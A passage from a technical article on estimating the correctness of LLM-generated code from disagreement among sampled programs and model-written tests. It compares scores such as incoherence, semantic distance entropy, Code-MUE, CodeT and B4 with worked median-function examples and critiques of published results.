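| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

A second sample reveals at least a third of the tasks with errors, and the gains shrink after about ten samples. Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different score based on running programs. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 with 5 samples to 0.77 with 25, but only to 0.78 with 100.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased GPT-4o's detection rate from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval, at almost no extra cost. But part of this increase may come from occasional errors that the model makes only at high temperatures. These are easy to detect because most of the other samples are right, so they raise the detection rate even if the errors the model already made at low temperatures remain undetected.

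Richter and Papadakis avoid this problem by measuring the share of all tasks on which ten samples agree and are all wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered that share from 15% to 10% on MBPP+ and from 39% to 30% on LiveCodeBench. So a higher temperature exposes some repeated mistakes, but most remain.

### Can incoherence rank models?

Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks on which their samples disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@1, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence can reliably replace oracle-based evaluation. If so, researchers could keep comparing models on new tasks without writing reference solutions, with less risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

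The agreement is weaker when the comparison includes the size of the errors as well as the number of tasks affected. The earlier version of the paper lists each model's mean error and mean incoherence, and the rankings by these two figures have a correlation of 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. On MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest incoherence and DeepSeek R1 the lowest error. Twelve of the 16 models had a mean error between 26% and 32%, so small differences could change their order. The correlation also depends on the choice of models, because a group ranging from small open models to the best of 2025 is easier to rank than a group of similarly strong ones.

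A ranking by incoherence favours models that repeat their mistakes, and models differ greatly in how often they do. These are Valentin and colleagues' HumanEval results for five of the models:

| Model | Mean error | Detection rate | Mean error on tasks with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
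| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 72% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |

Agreement between samples was a better sign of correctness for Llama 3 8B, the least accurate of the 16 models, than for Claude 4 Opus. Greater ability can't fully explain this, since DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly as accurate as the Claude models and their errors were much easier to detect. The Claude models may simply vary less from one sample to the next at the same temperature.

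Incoherence still seems to go along with errors on harder tasks. Dai et al. (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, sampled programs for two sets of contest problems, LiveCodeBench and CodeElo, and measured the share of inputs on which at least two programs gave different outputs. For all three models they tested, the code was less likely to be correct when this share was larger.

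*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports a weaker link. On LiveCodeBench, incoherence predicted whether a model's first program was correct with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.69, including 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures may understate how well incoherence predicts correctness, because the paper describes its version as comparing a model's main behaviour with the alternatives, whereas the original definition compares two random samples. Another score in the paper, which is half the originally defined incoherence except in how it treats crashes, reached 0.79 to 0.83.

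None of these studies repeats the ranking of models on harder tasks, where there is reason to doubt it would be as reliable. Richter and Papadakis found that, depending on the model, all ten samples agreed but were wrong on 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. If two models each failed on 60% of tasks, and the samples agreed on 18% of tasks despite being wrong for one model and 32% for the other, their samples would disagree on 42% and 28% of tasks. The model that repeats its mistakes more often would look considerably better, although both fail on equally many tasks.

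## How should the disagreement be turned into one score?

Running the samples gives behaviour groups and a record of the inputs on which the groups differ. To rank answers or set a threshold, we have to reduce this to one number, and different formulas can rank the same problems in opposite orders.

In the median example, six of the ten samples are correct (A), three return the upper middle value (B) and one doesn't sort (C). Suppose we run them on ten inputs. A and B differ on five of these, A and C on eight, and B and C on nine. Here are five possible scores:

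| Score | Value | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group's share | 0.6 | Size of the largest group |
| Number of groups | 3 | How many behaviours appear |
| Entropy | 0.90 | Sizes of all the groups |
| SDE | 0.165 | Sizes, and how often the groups differ |
| DSDE | 0.23 | The same, measured from the program the user receives |

A high value means confidence for the largest group's share and uncertainty for the other four.

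### Scores that use only the groups

The number of groups is the crudest score. It is 2 whether ten samples split nine to one or five to five. The largest group's share and the entropy both use the sizes, but they can disagree about which problem is more doubtful:

| Split of ten samples | Largest share | Chance that two random samples differ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
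| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The second problem is safer when scored by the share of samples showing the most common behaviour, but clearly more doubtful when scored by entropy. The chance that two samples differ (drawing with replacement) is the same for both problems. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict what the next sample will do, which is not quite the same as how likely the most common behaviour is to be right. If correct programs agree while mistakes scatter, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe assume, three isolated mistakes are less worrying than a rival group of four.

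### Adding the distance between behaviours

All of these scores treat two programs that differ on one input in ten the same as two that differ on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* proposes two scores that also count how often programs differ. The distance $d_{ij}$ between groups $i$ and $j$ is the average difference between their results over the test inputs. If each input counts as 0 when the results match and 1 when they differ, the distances in the median example are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

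*Semantic distance entropy* (SDE) adds up the distances between all pairs of groups, weighted by the groups' shares $p_i$ and $p_j$:

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

For the median example, this gives

$$0.6\cdot0.3\cdot0.5 + 0.6\cdot0.1\cdot0.8 + 0.3\cdot0.1\cdot0.9 = 0.165$$

*Dominant semantic distance entropy* (DSDE) measures everything from the group $c^*$ that contains the first program, which is the one the user would receive:

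$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i\neq c^*} p_i\,d_{c^*i}$$

DSDE is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.23 if the user receives a correct program, 0.39 if they receive the program that returns the upper middle value, and 0.75 if they receive the program that doesn't sort. SDE, entropy and the largest share are the same in all three cases.

When each input is scored 0 or 1, DSDE is the error rate the samples would have if the user's program were right. In the median example, A is right, so a random sample has a 0.23 chance of failing on a random one of these inputs.

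The paper illustrates the value of distance with two contest problems. The samples split eight to two on each, so the entropy is 0.50 for both. On the digit-replacement problem, the two groups differed on only one of ten inputs, and SDE is 0.016. On the other problem, about pouring water between a glass and a mug, the groups differed on every input and both groups were wrong. SDE there is 0.16.

DSDE rises further, from 0.02 to 0.80. Distance accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor of four arises because the user's program was in the group of eight on the first problem and in the group of two on the second.

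Even a small distance can reflect a serious difference. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest number, starting from N, whose first two digits multiply to give the third. Four of ten programs skipped N itself, so they failed only when N was already a solution. The groups differed on 30% of the inputs. The user's program was one of the four, so it was wrong even though it passed two-thirds of the tests. Distance-based scores suit people who want to know how often a program will fail, but someone who needs a program that never fails may prefer a score that treats every difference as serious.

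### The cost of a crash

The published scores are slightly more complicated because they treat crashes separately. An input counts as 1 if only one of the two programs crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors, and 0.6 if both crash with the same error.

Because of the 0.6, an input that crashes all ten samples in the same way adds 0.06 to every distance between groups when there are ten inputs, even though it reveals no difference between the samples. It adds nothing if the samples all belong to one group, so an invalid input can make existing disagreement look worse but can't create it.

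The exact penalties seem to matter little. Only two or three of the ten inputs per problem involved a crash. Fitting the three penalties to part of the data and testing them on the rest changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

### How much distance improves the ranking

The main test, from May 2026, used 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, ten samples per problem at temperature 0.6 and ten inputs. The AUROC measures how well each score predicted whether the first program was right.

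| Model | SDE | DSDE | Incoherence | Entropy over a judge's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.687 |

DSDE beat SDE by 0.01 to 0.02 on these four models. On DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, SDE was ahead by 0.01. The paper suggests that measuring from the first program works less well when that program is unusual for the model.

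Part of the AUROC comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DSDE's AUROC was 0.81 over all problems but only 0.73 to 0.76 within each of the three difficulty levels. For Claude Opus 4.5 on easy problems, it was 0.48, but the model solved 95% of them, leaving too few failures for a reliable figure.

Distance's large advantage over entropy in the table may come partly from the grouping, because the last column uses groups formed by a judge model instead of by running the programs. The paper's test of time limits probably contains a fairer comparison. It includes a score called "SE", which the paper doesn't define. This is most likely ordinary entropy over the groups formed by running the programs, since it changes with the time limit for each run and its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini is 0.824, far above the 0.607 for the judge's groups.

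If so, distance does very little to improve predictions of whether a program is right. At the three time limits tested, SDE beat this entropy by 0.002 to 0.010 and DSDE beat it by about 0.02. Distance helped more in predicting the share of tests a program would pass, where the rank correlation was −0.52 for the entropy, −0.58 for SDE and −0.62 for DSDE. How the programs are grouped matters far more here than which formula summarises the groups.

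### Why did incoherence do so much worse?

The low figures for incoherence are puzzling because it is almost the same score as SDE. Incoherence is the probability that two random samples give different outputs on a random input. Draw the first program from group $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the second from group $j$ with probability $p_j$. They then differ on a share $d_{ij}$ of the inputs, so

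$$I = \sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij} = 2\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij} = 2\,\text{SDE}$$

This holds exactly when each input counts as 0 or 1. In the median example, incoherence on the ten inputs is 0.33, twice the SDE of 0.165. SDE is therefore the minimum error that incoherence implies. Doubling a score doesn't change how it ranks the answers, so the two should have the same AUROC. For GPT-3.5, however, their AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.67.

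The paper attributes the gap to its finer measure of distance, because it classifies incoherence as a score that records only whether two behaviours agree. That is true for a single input, but over many inputs incoherence, like SDE, is higher for programs that differ more often.

Crash costs are the only real difference between the formulas, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16. The fitted costs barely changed the result, and if "SE" is ordinary entropy, it did nearly as well without crash costs. But the fitting never produced a cost of zero for matching errors, so this is not a direct test.

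Random sampling of pairs can't explain much either. Valentin and colleagues compare one random pair of programs on each of 1,000 inputs, so if the true incoherence is 0.33, the estimate will typically be off by only about 0.015. With ten inputs, the typical error would be 0.15, which could seriously distort the score, but the paper's timings list 1,000 inputs for incoherence.

The number of inputs seems equally unimportant, since adding more hardly changed DSDE. The kind of input may matter more. Valentin and colleagues built their software for benchmarks where each task is a Python function with typed arguments. Many LiveCodeBench programs read their input as text, and a fuzzer that alters this text without regard to its format could produce mostly invalid inputs.

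Measuring from the model's main behaviour, as the paper says incoherence does, can't explain the gap either, because DSDE also measures from one behaviour and was the best score.

That leaves the implementation or the data, and the results suggest a problem there. GPT-3.5 solved 31% of the problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 49%, yet their results are almost identical for every score except incoherence. For HonestCoder, a score that compares program texts in several ways, the AUROC is the same to three decimal places overall and at each level of difficulty. Two different sets of programs are very unlikely to produce that by chance. If both rows come from largely the same programs, the result for incoherence should not have changed from 0.67 to 0.53, which suggests an error in how the experiment calculated or matched the incoherence scores.

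Results from the original software support this explanation. On MBPP, Valentin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between GPT-4o's incoherence and its error. On the same benchmark, SDE had a rank correlation of −0.60 with the share of tests GPT-4o-mini passed. The models and outcomes differ, but we would expect about these correlations from two versions of one score. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence against incoherence.

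The reported time savings need a similar correction. SDE and DSDE took 5.7 seconds per problem, while incoherence took 27 seconds, mostly because it ran programs on 1,000 inputs instead of ten. Incoherence calculated from the same ten inputs would take no longer than SDE.

### Code-MUE and the agreement matrix

Ren and colleagues also use partial agreement between programs, but they summarise it differently. Their method, Code-MUE (July 2026), builds a table of how often each pair of samples agrees and calculates an entropy from the table as a whole. It has four steps:

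1. Run all $N$ samples on the same inputs.
2. Build the agreement matrix $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which programs $i$ and $j$ behave the same. Every program agrees fully with itself, so the diagonal entries are 1.
3. Divide by $N$ to get $\rho = W/N$. Physicists call a matrix of this kind a density matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, which describe the main patterns of agreement, are never negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them like probabilities.
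4. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy, and divide it by its maximum:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k \lambda_k\ln\lambda_k$$

Take just one program of type A and one of type B from the median example. They agree on half of the inputs, so

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $\rho$ are 0.75 and 0.25, and their entropy is 0.56. If the programs agreed on every input, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 0 and the entropy 0. If they never agreed, the eigenvalues would both be 0.5 and the entropy would be ln 2 = 0.69, the same as for two separate groups.

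For all ten samples, the eigenvalues are 0.714, 0.191, 0.095 and seven zeros. Their entropy is 0.78, or 0.34 after dividing by ln 10. Ordinary entropy is higher, at 0.90, because it does not account for the inputs on which the groups agree. If no two groups agreed on any input, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two entropies would be equal.

Ren and colleagues argue that the von Neumann entropy is better than the average agreement, because one large group with a few outliers can have the same average as several rival groups. For example, if programs in different groups never agree, ten programs split 7, 1, 1, 1 have the same average agreement as ten split 6, 4. The von Neumann entropy rates the 7, 1, 1, 1 split as more uncertain, but that may be the wrong order for predicting correctness.

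The Code-MUE experiments don't show whether the matrix calculation helps. They compare Code-MUE with scores based on wording, embeddings, program length and token probabilities, none of which involves running the programs. A comparison with ordinary entropy or average agreement over the same runs would have shown what the eigenvalues add.

### What the correlation of −0.98 means

The experiments covered four tasks and eight models, four commercial and four open. The commercial models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The open models came from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen families and had about seven or eight billion parameters each. Each model wrote 100 programs per problem at temperature 1.0. The table gives the range across the models.

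| Task | Benchmark | Problems | Rank correlation with correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a function | HumanEval | 164 | −0.70 to −0.99 | 0.64–0.92 |
| Writing a program from a description | MBPP | 200 | −0.73 to −0.87 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Repairing a program | QuixBugs | 40 | −0.50 to −0.98 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Translating a program | CodeNet | 200 | −0.70 to −0.97 | 0.66–0.91 |

Code-MUE had the strongest correlation in all 32 combinations of model and task and the highest AUROC in 26 of them. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in only ten of the 16 combinations that used CodeNet or MBPP, although Ren and colleagues write that it stayed above 0.85 on both.

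The headline correlation of −0.98 is for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval. According to the paper, it is a correlation across individual problems, and there is no mention of grouping problems into bins and averaging them, which would have inflated it. However, the paper also describes the correctness of each problem as a yes-or-no outcome, and that is hard to reconcile with such a high figure. If no two problems have the same uncertainty score and a share $p$ of the answers is right, the strongest possible rank correlation is

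$$|r_{\max}| = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This is never more than 0.87, even for a score that separates right from wrong perfectly. For GPT-4.1-mini, which solved 94% of the problems, the limit is 0.41.

Tied scores can raise the limit. But reaching −0.98 this way would require almost every problem the model got right to have exactly the same score, which in effect means 100 samples with identical behaviour. The model solved 94% of the problems with one attempt and 98% with five, so on some problems its samples must have included both right and wrong programs.

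A more likely explanation is that the correlation uses the share of the 100 samples that pass, rather than a single pass or fail result. A very strong correlation would then be unsurprising, because both numbers come from the same 100 programs, and more failing samples nearly always mean more disagreement as long as the correct group is the largest. The HumanEval results fit this explanation, since the correlation weakens almost exactly in step with accuracy, from −0.99 for GPT-4.1-mini to −0.70 for Mistral 7B, which solved 37%.

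Ren and colleagues also use an unusual definition of success when they calculate AUROC. They count a problem as solved if at least one of the 100 samples passes, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the score predicts whether a particular program is right. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate with five attempts implies that at most three HumanEval problems were unsolved, and with so few, its AUROC of 0.84 there is very uncertain.

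### Counting samples or weighting them by probability

All the scores so far weight each sample equally. Semantic entropy in its original form instead adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts in each group, which can change the result greatly. In Sharma and David's example, three wrong programs with different behaviours have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, so the weighted entropy is only 0.005. With equal weights, the entropy is ln 3 = 1.10, the highest value that three samples can give.

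Weighting by probability has two problems for programs. First, if we draw samples at random, common behaviours already appear more often, so multiplying by the probability counts this twice unless we first remove repeated texts. Second, the probability of a long text depends on many choices that don't affect what the program does.

Sharma and David's example of three equivalent GPT-3.5 programs shows how large this effect can be. The natural logarithms of their probabilities are −584.9, −582.3 and −624.1. The probabilities are so small that a computer may round them to zero, which happened in the experiments and made the unadjusted scores impossible to calculate. A standard remedy is to subtract the largest logarithm from all three before converting them. The weights are then 7%, 93% and practically zero, although the programs do the same thing. If they had behaved differently, the second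 would have dominated the score, possibly for purely stylistic reasons.

Adjusting for length makes the weights much more even. In the worked example, they become 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. This avoids extreme values, but the weights are no longer the probabilities with which the model writes these programs. Weighted and equal counts predicted correctness about equally well in Sharma and David's tests, and in those of Farquhar and colleagues on ordinary text, so counting each program equally is the sensible default.

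### How one formula arrives at 7.4

Sharma and David's own score of 7.4 for the three wrong programs comes from adding up $-\log_{10} p$ without any weighting:

$$0.0002 + 3.40 + 4.00 = 7.40$$

Nearly the whole score comes from two programs that together have a probability of 0.05%.

For a fixed number of groups, this formula gives its lowest score when the groups are equally large and a higher score as one becomes dominant, which is the opposite of how entropy behaves. Three equal groups would score only 1.43 on the same scale.

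The formula could still predict correctness because its score depends mostly on the number of groups. Five equally weighted samples can split in seven ways, from all five together to all five apart. Both the formula and entropy always give a higher score to a split with more groups, so they can rank two splits differently only when both have the same number of groups. For example, the formula scores a split of four and one higher than a split of three and two (1.83 versus 1.43, in natural logarithms), while entropy scores it lower (0.50 versus 0.67). Sharma and David leave open whether the number of groups alone would predict correctness. Their results suggest that it would do almost as well as the formula, at least with five samples.

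### What happens with only a few samples

The shares of ten samples are only estimates of the model's true probabilities, and entropy calculated from such estimates is too low on average. Suppose the true probabilities in the median example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.90. Different sets of samples give different estimates, with these averages:

| Samples | Average estimated entropy | Highest possible value | Average as a share of the highest |
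|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.61 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 0.19 |

The main reason is that small samples miss rare behaviours. A behaviour with a probability of 10% is absent from about a third of sets of ten samples.

Dividing by ln N, as Ren and colleagues do, causes a separate problem. It keeps the score between 0 and 1 but makes it depend heavily on the number of samples. In the last column, going from 10 to 100 samples nearly halves the score, although the model is exactly as uncertain as before. A threshold chosen with one number of samples is therefore unreliable with another.

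The simplest correction for the bias, the Miller–Madow correction, adds $(m-1)/(2n)$ to the estimate, where $m$ is the number of groups observed and $n$ is the number of samples. With ten samples, it raises the average estimate in the example from 0.78 to 0.87. Another approach uses the fraction of samples that are alone in their group to estimate the total probability of behaviours not yet observed. If one sample in ten is alone, the estimate is about 10%.

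Neither correction helps when all the samples agree, which is the case that matters most to a user deciding whether to trust a program. There is then only one observed group and no sample is alone in its group, so the corrected entropy is still zero. No formula can remove the bias entirely for every possible set of probabilities.

Scores based on pairs of programs are easier to correct. As with incoherence, comparing programs with themselves makes SDE and DSDE too low. With $n$ samples, the scores are too low by a fraction $1/n$ on average, apart from the special treatment of crashes. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ removes this bias and raises SDE from 0.165 to 0.183 for the median example. The correction doesn't change the ranking of problems with the same number of samples.

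Even an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample, and published results differ on how much this matters. Code-MUE's rank correlation with correctness was −0.53 with five samples, −0.80 with 25 and −0.83 with 100. DSDE was less sensitive to small samples. Its AUROC on LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o-mini was 0.78 with three programs and three inputs, and 0.84 with ten of each.

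## What do tests written by the model itself add?

A test case can reveal a mistake that all the samples share, which a score based on disagreement would miss. For example, median programs that all return 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2] fail a test case whose expected output is 2.5. A user who has no test cases can ask the model to write some, but the expected outputs then come from the same model as the programs, so they may be wrong too.

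### From the largest group to CodeT

The first methods of this kind chose one program from many. AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system for programming contests, ran its samples on generated inputs, grouped the samples that gave the same outputs and favoured the largest groups. MBR-EXEC, from the same year, chooses the program whose results agree best with those of the other samples. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, one version counts only samples that match on every test, and another gives credit for partial agreement.

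Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, added expected outputs. CodeT gives the model a function's description and first line, followed by the start of an `assert` statement, and the model completes it with an input and an output. CodeT then runs every program on every test case and groups the programs that pass exactly the same ones. The score of a group is

$$\text{score} = |S_x| \cdot |S_y|$$

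where $|S_x|$ is the number of programs in the group and $|S_y|$ is the number of test cases they pass. CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score.

CodeT assumes that the model writes programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. It also ignores what a program returns when a test fails, so it puts two programs that fail the same tests with different outputs in one group, which is a false merge.

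The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved when each method chose one of 100 programs. In the last column, the tests came from code-davinci-002, the strongest of the five models.

| Model | Random choice | Largest group by outputs | CodeT, own tests | CodeT, stronger model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 65.8 | – |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
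| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 44.5 | 47.1 |
| CodeGen 16B | 29.7 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 47.7 |
| InCoder 6B | 16.4 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 26.8 |

Expected outputs clearly helped here, and better tests helped the weaker models most. CodeT used up to 500 tests per problem, but code-davinci-002 solved 56.5% of problems with at most ten tests each. The gains were small on harder problems. On CodeContests, a set of contest problems, CodeT raised the share solved from 0.7% to 2.1%.

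In one HumanEval problem, the task was to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 model-written tests, while the 61 correct programs passed 218, so some of the tests must have been wrong. Counting tests alone would have favoured the wrong group. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so it scored the correct group higher, at 13,298 against 6,780.

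### When the tests share the programs' mistake

In the median example, six programs are correct (A), three return the upper middle value when the count is even (B), and one doesn't sort (C). Suppose the model writes five test cases. In the first version of these tests, all the expected outputs are right. In the second, the model repeats mistake B.

| Test input | Expected, sound tests | Expected, tests with mistake B | A returns | B returns | C returns |
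|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| [10, 20] | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

These are the CodeT scores:

| Group | With sound tests | With mistake B in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 5 = 30 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| B | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| C | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

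With sound tests, CodeT chooses a correct program by a wide margin. With the faulty tests, it chooses B, although twice as many programs are correct. Choosing from the largest group of programs with matching outputs would have been right both times.

Sound tests are most valuable when the correct programs are a minority. If three programs were correct and six made mistake B, the largest group would be wrong. But CodeT would score the correct group 3 × 5 = 15 and the wrong one 6 × 2 = 12.

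### The theory of unreliable programs and unreliable tests

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, worked out how to choose when both the programs and the tests may be wrong. Their model has four unknown probabilities:

- $\theta_x$: a program is right
- $\theta_y$: a test is right
- $\theta_1$: a wrong program passes a right test
- $\theta_0$: a wrong program passes a wrong test

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The statistical model assumes that at least one sample is correct, that all correct programs pass the same tests, and that mistakes in programs and tests are independent. On HumanEval, $\theta_1$, the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, varied widely from problem to problem, while $\theta_0$, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test, was mostly close to zero. A wrong program can easily pass a correct test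 that doesn't touch its mistake, but it has to make a matching mistake to pass a wrong test.

Under the model, the simpler rule of choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows. With a fixed set of tests, however, each additional wrong program raises the chance that some wrong program will pass as many tests as the correct ones do.

CodeT does better with more programs, provided that enough of them are right. As the number of samples grows, the group sizes settle at their true shares, and the right group beats a given wrong group if

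$$\theta_x\, n_y > \theta'\, n'$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of right tests, $\theta'$ is the probability that a sample falls into the wrong group, and $n'$ is the number of tests that group passes. If the inequality is reversed, more samples make the wrong choice more certain. This happens in the median example with faulty tests, where 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is less than 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Simple majority agreement ignores the tests, so with many samples it only needs the right behaviour to be more common than any single wrong one ($\theta_x > \theta'$).

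B4 takes each group in turn and supposes that it is the right one. The tests that the group passes must then be right and all the others wrong. B4 counts how often the remaining programs pass each sort of test and checks how plausible those counts are:

$$\text{Beta}(n_1+1,\, m_1-n_1+1)\cdot \text{Beta}(n_0+1,\, m_0-n_0+\beta_0)\cdot \text{Beta}(n_x+\alpha,\, N-n_x+1)\cdot \text{Beta}(n_y+\alpha,\, M-n_y+1)$$

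Beta is a standard function that comes from averaging over an unknown probability. The group contains $n_x$ of the $N$ programs and passes $n_y$ of the $M$ tests. The other programs pass $n_1$ of their $m_1$ runs on tests assumed to be right and $n_0$ of their $m_0$ runs on tests assumed to be wrong. A large $\alpha$ favours large groups that pass many tests, and a large $\beta_0$ corresponds to the belief that wrong programs almost never pass wrong tests.

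The next table shows the percentage of problems on which each rule chose a correct program, counting only problems with both correct and incorrect samples. The last column spans three settings of $\beta_0$.

| Benchmark and model | Random | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 78.5–80.5 |
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 56.8–58.0 |
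| APPS introductory, Codex | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7–64.4 |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 23.1–25.2 |

Majority agreement did about as well as any other rule when two-thirds of the samples were right, but it did worse than choosing at random on the competition problems. One likely reason is that this experiment grouped programs by the tests they passed, not by their outputs. On a hard problem, many programs fail every test, so they form one large group even though their failures are unrelated. CodeT and B4 avoid that group because its programs pass no tests.

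The gains from B4 look smaller on newer problems. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 182 LiveCodeBench problems from 2025. B4 raised the share that GPT-5.2 solved from 62.7% to 64.5%, but with Llama 3.1 8B the share fell from 16.3% to 10.1%. The theory would lead us to expect a drop for the weakest model, since few of its programs were right.

B4 is also vulnerable to shared mistakes. In the median example with the faulty tests, if A is right, the other four programs passed the three wrong tests in 9 of 12 runs, which is very unlikely under B4's assumptions. If B is right, none of the tests are wrong, so there are no such unlikely passes. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and $\beta_0 = 10$, A still scores 33 times as high as B. With $\beta_0 = 10{,}000$, a setting from the experiments, B scores more than $10^{23}$ times as high as A.

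Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that $\theta_0$ can rise when a model misreads a request, and they suggest a larger $\beta_0$ for such cases. This appears backwards, because a larger $\beta_0$ shifts B4's prior toward even lower values of $\theta_0$.

B4 simplifies its calculation by assuming that the programs in a group are either all right or all wrong. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, calculated the exact probability for each program instead. With B4's usual settings, this changed none of the choices in 6,456 comparisons, so better choices would have to come from better tests or assumptions rather than more exact arithmetic.

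### Tests that separate rival programs

Many tests don help choose between two programs because both pass or both fail. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced S*, a method that generates inputs to tell such programs apart. S* first groups the sampled programs by their outputs. For each pair of groups, it gives a model one program from each and has the model write inputs on which the two should differ. S* then runs both programs on those inputs and has the model choose the better program based on the results. The final answer comes from the group that wins the most comparisons.

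The model therefore doesn't have to predict an output before seeing any, but it still has to recognise the right one. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it would have to choose between A's 2.5 and B's 3, and it would choose 3 if it took the median to be the upper middle value.

Li and colleagues compared four ways to choose among eight samples on LiveCodeBench. All four first used the public tests, the few examples that come with each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

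| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| Generated tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| Judge model | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| Separating inputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 57.5 |

Separating inputs did best for every model, but only by about two points on average and in a single run. Generated tests beat the public ones by an average of 1.5 points across the paper's four results. The paper concludes that they bring no improvement, but the average it gives for them, 53.1, doesn't match those results.

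The headline gains for S* are much larger, with GPT-4o mini rising from 40.9% to 61.3% on another version of LiveCodeBench. Much of that gain comes from a separate stage in which the model repairs its programs using the public tests. Even with separating inputs, S* often chose the wrong program. On CodeContests, it solved 48.5% of the problems with OpenAI's o1-mini, while always choosing a correct program when there was one would have solved 58.2%.

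### How often are the expected outputs wrong?

*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) checked model-written test cases against reference solutions and found that 60% to 73% were right on average, depending on the model and benchmark. If 70% of tests are right and the errors are independent, a correct program passes all ten tests in a set of ten only 2.8% of the time. Counting the tests a program passes therefore makes more sense than requiring it to pass them all. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* found that giving partial credit this way worked consistently better with seven open models.

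*Aligning Requirement* argues that tests favour correct programs as long as more than half of the tests are right. That holds if the tests' errors are scattered, but not if they match the programs' errors. Suppose that only two of the three even-length median tests contain mistake B, so 60% of the tests are right. A then passes three tests and B passes four, so counting passed tests selects the wrong program. CodeT would still choose A, by 18 to 12, because A has more programs.

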